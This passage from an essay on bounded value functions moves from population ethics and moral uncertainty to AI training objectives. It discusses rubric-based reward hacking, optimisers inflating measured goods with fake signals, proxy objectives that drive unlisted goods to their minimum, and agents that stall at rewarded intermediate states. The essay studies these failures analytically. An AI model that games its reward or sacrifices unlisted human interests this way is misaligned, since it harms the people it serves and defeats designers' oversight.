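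The number 10¹⁷ is a low estimate of how many animals have lived on Earth. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Even if a mouse counts as only a fiftieth of a person, these mammals would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people.

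Earth's past population alone may therefore be enough to make these theories nearly linear in population for choices about the next few generations, but not for choices about the whole future. Tarsney and Thomas quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, which would make Earth's past population negligible. Near-linearity would then depend on there being many such civilisations elsewhere, which they regard as much less certain.

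### Limiting only the difference we make

An agent could try to regain its protection by leaving out whatever it can't affect, for example by evaluating only its causal future, the part of the universe its actions could influence. Tarsney and Thomas show that two agents who do this can work against each other even if they have the same values and full information.

Suppose that each agent wants the highest average wellbeing in its own future. Ann acts first and creates one person, who will either have a wellbeing of 0 and die before Ben acts, or have a wellbeing of −1 and live afterwards. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben leaves that person out of his average because they have already died, and he creates one person at 6. The average in Ann's future is then 3. If Ann creates the person at −1, Ben creates three people at 5, because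 that makes the average 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider applying the bounded function to the difference that humanity makes to the universe. The agent then needs a 63 per cent chance again, however many civilisations there are elsewhere. The bound has to be low enough for us to get close to it, or value will be nearly linear over everything we could achieve.

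One objection to a difference-making bound is that it violates *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome that good or better, and for some level it is more likely. The principle says that the dominant option is better. For example, suppose there is an even chance of zero or ten civilisations elsewhere, and more civilisations are always better. The agent can choose between two plans.

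| | If there are none elsewhere | If there are ten elsewhere | Expected value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | adds 11, total 11 | adds 10, total 20 | 0.99997 |
| Plan B | adds 21, total 21 | adds 2, total 12 | 0.93 |

Plan A gives the universe an even chance of 11 or 20 civilisations, and Plan B gives it an even chance of 12 or 21. Plan B stochastically dominates Plan A, but the agent chooses Plan A because it is sure to make a large difference. An agent that maximised the expected value of any increasing function of the universe's total would choose Plan B.

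Wilkinson finds stochastic dominance overwhelmingly plausible. He argues that anyone who rejects it must hold either that replacing an outcome with a better one can fail to improve a gamble, or that something matters besides the value and probability of the outcomes. A defender of difference-making bounds could accept the second claim and say that people are responsible for what they add, not for how the universe turns out. That may be a reasonable view of responsibility, but it is awkward for an agent whose purpose is to make the world as good as possible.

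### If we don't know whether value is bounded

Someone unsure whether value is bounded might give some weight to both kinds of view. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty of doing so with three utilitarian views, each with a one-third chance of being right. The numbers are only examples, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The common-sense utopia is confined to our solar system.

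| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the agent averages across the columns, the common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53, so the agent should gamble it on the best future only if the chance of success is above 53 per cent. But this method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, and nothing in the views requires that. Multiplying every number in a column by 10,000 doesn't change which choices are best on that view, but it gives the view 10,000 times as much influence on the average.

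Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above imply the same trade-offs between bads, so it is natural to give the worst future the same value, −10,000, on both. Every number in the unbounded column must then be multiplied by 10,000, which makes the best future worth 10,000 and the common-sense utopia worth 1. The two bounded views imply the same trade-offs between goods, so their positive numbers can stay the same. Averaging on this scale reduces the chance needed from 53 per cent to about one in 3,800.

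The method also affects choices that could end in disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The next table shows the average of the three views under four ways of putting them on a common scale.

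| What the views agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| the gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| the gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| the gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| the comparisons in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

Only the first method favours the safe option. Variance normalisation works like variance voting but uses a fixed range of possible outcomes. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's calculation, it puts the safe option only slightly ahead.

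Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first three methods are implausible because the best and worst feasible futures depend on how much of the universe we can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that this amount was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using one of these methods would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on familiar choices by a similar factor, just because the universe turned out to be larger. They conclude that on the more plausible methods, the unbounded view should usually have more influence than the bounded ones when every option is better than extinction.

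Beckstead and Thomas show that some agents can't avoid recklessness whichever scale they choose. Suppose that an agent ranks options by expected utility, as does every theory it finds possible. Suppose also that it prefers one option to another whenever some of these theories rank that option higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a positively weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one theory's utility function is unbounded above, so is the sum, and even the slightest confidence in that theory makes the agent reckless. This is a more general form of the problem that McLaughlin raised for MacAskill's compromise between moral views.

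The agent could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most likely. But if it were about equally confident in a bounded theory and a linear one, a small shift in confidence could change the chance it needs from 63 per cent to one in 20 billion.

### Limits on each good and limits on the total

The examples so far have counted civilisations as if they contained a single good. With several goods, the losses depend on whether the agent limits the value of each good or of the total. Suppose the agent has 10 units of pleasure and 0.1 units of friendship. If it limits the total, the value is 1 − e^(−T), where T is the sum of the two amounts. If it limits each good separately, an amount x of either good has value 1 − e^(−x), and the agent adds the two values.

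| Choice | Linear sum | Limit on the total | Limit on each good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion more pleasure or 0.1 more friendship, for certain | pleasure | pleasure | friendship |
| chance needed to stake everything on 20 billion of pleasure and 0.1 of friendship | 1 in 2 billion | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| chance needed to stake everything on 20 billion of each | 1 in 4 billion | 99.996% | 55% |

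A limit on total value affects only the agent's attitude to risk, so the agent never refuses a vast opportunity that is certain. With separate limits, the agent would turn down even a certain, vast amount of pleasure for an extra 0.1 of friendship, because the friendship would add 0.086 to overall value, almost 2,000 times the 0.000045 that the pleasure would add. If the agent already had 20 billion units of pleasure, it would give up all but about 2.5 of them for the same gain in friendship.

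A pluralist who dreads a universe of happiness machines wants separate limits because they create some preference for friendship. But much is lost if friendship is scarce because it is very hard to produce. The agent would then use enormous resources for tiny gains in friendship rather than for pleasure on a cosmic scale.

Separate limits also make the agent less cautious when a prize includes the scarce good. In the last row it accepts a 55 per cent chance, because it can still gain nearly all the possible value of friendship. With a limit on total value, 10 units of pleasure already bring the agent so close to the limit that it won't take a serious risk for any amount of friendship.

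Separate limits can fail to maintain a balance between goods if they apply to the whole universe. Suppose each good is worth x/(1 + x), a unit of pleasure takes 1 unit of resources, a unit of friendship takes 4, and an optimiser has 100 units of resources. In an otherwise empty universe, it makes 34 units of pleasure and 16.5 of friendship. If there are a million units of each good elsewhere, both curves are nearly straight over the range it can affect, so it makes 100 units of pleasure and no friendship. If there are a million units of pleasure elsewhere but only a thousand of friendship, it makes 25 units of friendship and no pleasure. Applying each limit only to what the optimiser adds would restore the mixture, but the optimiser would then sometimes prefer a plan like Plan A, which gives the universe worse prospects.

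## What has happened when learning systems were given separately limited objectives?

So far, we have assumed that the optimiser always picks the plan with the highest score, but a learning system may not. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. If the system pursues one objective and drops the rest, the reward may be highest when it does so, or the reward may favour balance and the system may have failed to learn the behaviour it rewards. Capping each objective or giving it diminishing returns can correct a badly shaped reward, but can't ensure that the system learns the behaviour a good reward favours.

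Experiments with training rewards can test whether a limited objective leads to balanced behaviour, and the arithmetic of budgets and marginal value is the same whatever the scores measure. They can't show whether the value of pleasure or friendship has a limit, because a reward has no value of its own. A designer uses a chatbot's score for tact, for example, to change how the chatbot behaves.

### Two objectives over a hundred steps

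*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations. At each step, the model read a few numbers about the current state and its rewards, then replied with an amount to harvest or consume. Each benchmark had ten trials of 100 steps.

In one benchmark, each of two models had to keep two bodily quantities near their targets while random changes pushed them up or down. Too much or too little of either lowered the reward. Resources were unlimited, so regulating one quantity took nothing from the other. Even so, both models often kept consuming for one quantity after it had passed its target, and sometimes they stopped correcting the other. One model began to consume more with each step. Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to regulate.

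The shape of the objective can't explain this failure. Overshooting a target reduced the reward, and without a shared budget there was nothing to gain from neglecting the other quantity.

Another benchmark did have a budget of up to 10 units that the model could harvest at each step. It divided them between two objectives, and each further unit for an objective earned less than the one before. If x units of either objective were worth √x, for example, harvesting 500 units for each over 100 steps would give a total of 44.7, while harvesting 1,000 for one and none for the other would give 31.6. Both models frequently put everything into one objective, often after dividing the harvest sensibly for a while.

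The models performed much better when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence to the instructions saying that balancing the totals was beneficial. The rewards did not change, and the advice already followed from the diminishing returns described in the instructions. This suggests that the models had trouble acting on the objective, not that the objective was wrong. Some runs still failed with the hint.

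Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggest several causes of the failures. The models may increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions, or developers may have trained them on linear sums of rewards, for which concentrating on one objective is often good enough. The experiment could not test the second idea, because that would require two models trained alike except for the shape of their rewards. A later abstract of *BioBlue* offers copying as a hypothesis and leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives.

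The results have other limits. Both models are old by the standards of 2026. Their rewards were described in the conversation but not used to train them. The task had no version with linear rewards, so we can't tell whether diminishing returns made the models more balanced. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures but give no total scores, so it is also unclear how much the failures lowered the scores.

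### Limits inside a training reward

Other researchers have put limits or curves into the training reward itself. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas made a case for concave functions in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2023). In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set a separate limit for each reward model, a system that scores a chatbot's answers. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied a log-sigmoid function to each reward before adding:

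f(x) = ln(1/(1 + e^(−x))).

This function is strictly concave, bounded above by zero and unbounded below. Raising a score from −10 to −9 adds almost exactly 1, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds about 0.00003. A training system therefore gains most by raising the lowest score. As with moral views that limit goods but not bads, one sufficiently bad score can outweigh any number of excellent ones.

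More recent training often uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a language model on writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions. They start with a weighted sum of scores. To encourage balanced improvement, they add a saturation function, which makes gains on a criterion count for less beyond a threshold. They also add a veto, which can cancel the rewards from every other criterion if an answer fails a critical one. They model interactions between criteria, and they stretch the differences between high scores to distinguish very good answers from good ones. Stretching high scores works against saturation if both apply to the same criterion.

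After training on a little over 5,000 examples, the model's average on seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5. This comparison with the model before training measures the effect of the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of saturation. The average is itself a linear sum, so a 13-point gain on one test, more than a third of the total improvement, helps hide a fall of nearly 2 points on a test of following instructions.

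Huang and colleagues also found a "seesaw effect", in which training on strict instructions and creative writing at the same time often lowered overall performance. They therefore trained the model in two stages. Producing more of one good had made the other harder to achieve. Changing the value functions might lead to a different compromise, but it wouldn't remove that difficulty.

Saturation also doesn't make any criterion compulsory. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse an agent that weighs completing a task against following a rule of conduct. If the agent uses fixed linear weights, the probability that it chooses the task approaches one as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward breaking the rule.

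For example, suppose that an agent breaks a rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 − T)), where T is the value of the task. It breaks the rule 12 per cent of the time when T is 1, half the time when T is 3, and 99.9 per cent of the time when T is 10. If T is capped at 1, the probability never exceeds 12 per cent, however much is at stake. That is much lower, but still too high for a rule that people never want the agent to break. A veto reduces the probability to zero, though Brennan and colleagues point out that a mistaken prohibition can also do harm.

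### A checklist already has caps

A rubric criterion scored between 0 and 1 can add no more than its weight to the total. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes the usual reward as a weighted checklist of this kind, with negative weights for faults, so the credit for each merit and the penalty for each fault are both capped. Training on such checklists therefore tests separately capped objectives.

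The results are not encouraging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a language model judging without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on rubrics. A judge from another family of models ranked the systems in the same order. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent made no difference to how appropriate they were, so length was not the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without reinforcement learning, produced a better model than the untrained one, so the data were not the cause either.

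Changing how the scores were combined, without rewording the criteria, restored some of the lost appropriateness. The model recovered a third of it when it earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, and nearly 40 per cent when the judge gave the whole list a single score. The capped sum therefore caused part of the loss, but most of the loss remained after either change.

Dependencies between criteria may explain why adding up their scores works badly. Suppose one criterion rewards the right diagnosis and another rewards a clear explanation of it. A clear explanation of the wrong diagnosis earns credit on the second criterion, although it may do more harm than a muddled one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tries to address such problems by drawing a graph of the dependencies and adjusting each score before adding them up. Capping each score separately wouldn't have the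 same effect, because the value of a clear explanation depends on whether the diagnosis is right.

The number of criteria for each quality also matters. If a checklist has ten criteria for thoroughness and one for tact, all equally weighted, thoroughness can contribute ten times as much to the score as tact. The same problem arose earlier when pleasure was split into a thousand goods, each with its own bound.

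### Limiting each outcome or the average

A designer must also decide whether a limit applies to each outcome or to the average over many outcomes. Suppose x units of a good are worth 1 − e^(−x/10). One policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces 10 units of pleasure and 10 of friendship in every run. Another produces 20 units of pleasure and no friendship in half its runs, and the reverse in the other half. Both average 10 units of each good.

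| Policy | Apply the function to each run, then average | Average the runs, then apply the function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of each good in every run | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 20 of one good and none of the other | 0.86 | 1.26 |

The second method can't distinguish a balanced policy from one that always abandons something. In a comment on their results, Pihlakas and colleagues describe the same problem with graphs of average behaviour, which look balanced if some runs maximise one objective and other runs maximise the other.

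Several formal objectives for learning systems apply their limits to averages. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives each policy one overall score per objective, then defines rules such as ranking policies by their lowest score, along with smooth versions of these rules. If the overall scores are averages over runs, both policies in the table score 10 for each good, so they tie under any rule of this kind. The lopsided policy leaves one good at zero in every run, but it would also fulfil an aspiration of 10 units of each good "in expectation", a phrase from the title of *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024).

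This doesn't always matter. If the runs are towns in one country and people can move between them, the averages may be what counts. But if each run is a possible future of the whole world, people will get only one of them, and it could have no friendship even if the average across runs is 10 units.

Brennan and colleagues give an example in which copies of an agent do best when they are balanced as a group, even though no single copy is balanced. Every copy faces the same situation in each generation. In 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards completing the task, and in the rest it rewards good conduct. Only copies that took the rewarded action leave successors. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but if every copy does so, they all die out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

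If q is the share of copies that choose the task, long-run growth is highest when q maximises

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which happens at q = 0.8. An individual copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. An optimiser that adds logarithms with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 divides its budget in the same proportions. The curve here applies to all the copies in one generation together. Applying it to each copy would miss the benefit of having different copies do different things, and averaging over generations before applying it would hide the risk of extinction. (The exact 80 to 20 split depends on all copies sharing the same situation and on unsuccessful copies leaving no successors at all.)

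The period each limit covers also matters. In the benchmark with a harvest of 10 units per step, diminishing returns applied to the running totals, so a model could alternate between the two objectives from step to step without losing much. If the objectives were food and water for someone who needs both every day, the limits would have to apply to each day separately.

### Goods left off the list

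All these methods assume that the designer has listed everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the list is incomplete. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes all draw on shared resources, and each has a minimum level. A robot gradually changes the world to maximize a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, until the proxy is as high as possible.

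Under their first theorem, the one Neth discusses, the robot drives every attribute that the proxy omits to its minimum. The theorem requires that the proxy be continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and that the world settle into a final state. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and get a higher score.

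This need not be a bad outcome. If true value is linear and the proxy mentions the good that yields the most value for the resources it uses, dropping everything else is the best plan. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome must be bad. Optimising the proxy will eventually take the world below any level of value, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind described if and only if, for every level of value, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

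Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more familiar set of sufficient conditions. Value and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Every attribute's marginal resource use must stay above some positive number. The ratio of its marginal value to its marginal resource use must never rise as the attribute increases, and must approach zero. An optimiser equalises this ratio across the goods it produces. Diminishing returns in what the person truly values therefore help to guarantee the loss, because further gains in the mentioned attributes become nearly worthless while losses elsewhere still matter.

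Diminishing returns in the proxy offer no protection, because a sum of logarithms or of functions like 1 − e^(−x) is still strictly increasing, so both theorems apply to it.

A proxy with a cap on each attribute is not strictly increasing, so the theorems don't apply to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommendation example shows how much such caps can help. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the system's proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resources than the one before.

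Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a total value of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. If revenue and engagement rise together and the other two fall together, the total climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the total is 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, value also rises at first and later falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

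Now suppose that revenue and engagement each have a cap. Suppose also, as in the table, that the system is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call efficient, meaning that it never changes an attribute more than it needs to for the score it gets.

| Cap on revenue and on engagement | Their final amounts | Total value of all four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.1 each | 14.1 |
| 7 | 7 each | 15.4 to 16 |
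| 5 | 5 each | 18 to 20 |
| 2 | 2 each | 17.6 |

With a cap of 5, the system needs to free some resources, but the proxy doesn't determine whether they come from diversity, wellbeing or both, so the table gives a range. Without efficiency, the system could end at (5, 5, 0, 0), which also gets the highest possible score. Its total of 10 is worse than the result with no cap. The unmentioned attributes are therefore safe only if the system also avoids needless changes. Even then, if the system is never quite sure that it has reached its caps, it can have a reason to take more resources, as in the earlier problem of endless checking.

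The earlier argument for bounded functions that never stop rising was that more of a good always adds some value. This is a disadvantage for goods the objective leaves out, because an optimiser that loses nothing by taking resources has a reason to take them for even the smallest gain.

A small penalty for using resources changes this. Suppose each unit of a good takes one unit of resources, and the optimiser loses a fixed amount of value for each unit of resources it uses. The table shows how much of the good it acquires before it stops.

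| Value function | Charge of 0.0001 | Charge of 0.000001 | No charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | never stops |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | 69 | 115 | never stops |
| the smaller of x and 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The charge represents whatever else people could have done with the resources, and a designer is unlikely to set it correctly. Under the logarithm, setting it a hundred times too low makes the optimiser take a hundred times as much. Under the bounded function, the same mistake makes it take about two thirds more. A bounded function with even a rough charge therefore limits the optimiser almost as tightly as a cap does, while still assigning more value to more of the good.

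Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned attribute as it is. Any gain in a suitable proxy would then be a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person could keep changing the proxy so that the robot always works on the attributes with the highest marginal value per unit of resources. The robot would work on revenue and engagement at (1, 1, 7, 7), then switch to diversity and wellbeing after the system passes (5, 5, 5, 5).

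If the robot is efficient and moves slowly enough, this makes the world better at each stage. Combining the two remedies does better still. The world approaches the best possible state if the robot leaves unmentioned attributes alone and the person always lists the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value for their cost. In effect, the person is applying the rule of equal marginal value by hand. This result assumes that true value is concave and that the robot doesn't stop the person from changing the proxy. The person must also notice when an unmentioned attribute is getting scarce, but in the example, the designer left out the community's wellbeing because it was so hard to measure.

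### Measures that an optimiser can inflate

An optimiser can neglect a listed good entirely if it can raise that good's score without producing any of it. In the earlier example of four goods, the budget is 100 and each unit costs 1 for pleasure, 2 for autonomy or knowledge, and 4 for friendship. If the objective measures friendship by counting friendly messages, the optimiser can send fake messages that score as a unit of friendship but cost only 0.1.

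| Value function of each measured good | Spent on fake messages | Real goods produced |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| the smaller of x and 20 | 2 | (20, 20, 19, 0) |
| ln x | 25 | (25, 12.5, 12.5, 0) |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | 4.8 | (24.6, 17.7, 17.7, 0) |

None of these optimisers produces any real friendship. The cap still limits the damage to the other goods, because the optimiser gains nothing from more than 20 fake units and puts almost all its budget into real pleasure, autonomy and knowledge. The logarithm does worse than both bounded functions because it always puts a quarter of the budget into whatever counts as friendship. With the straight line, the whole budget goes to fake messages.

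A cap also removes any reason to produce the real good once fake units have reached the cap. With 20 fake units in place, a real friendship would add nothing to the score, even if it required no resources. Under the logarithm or the other bounded function, such a friendship would still add a little.

Huang and colleagues found that, early in training, their model quickly learned to raise its reward by exploiting particular criteria without giving better answers. They looked through answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a new rubric that penalised those tricks. This let them train for longer without sudden jumps in reward, but the new rubric could only cover tricks they had already noticed.

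A measure can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing the two can be disastrous. In its main example, an agent that reaches the final goal receives a reward of M but must then spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward. An intermediate state on the way gives M/20 for every step the agent stays there. If M is 20 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps with no reward, going to the final goal averages about 0.02 per step and staying in the intermediate state gives 1 per step, so the agent never leaves the intermediate state.

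Capping the reward for each step would make this worse. If no step could earn more than 1, the final goal would lose 95 per cent of its reward and the stepping stone would lose nothing. Capping the total reward from the stepping stone would work. If that total were 50, an agent with 10,000 steps would earn at most 50 by staying at the stepping stone, but about 200 by returning to the final goal repeatedly. But to set this cap, the designer has to know which rewards are for means and which are for ends, and could then leave out the rewards for means instead.
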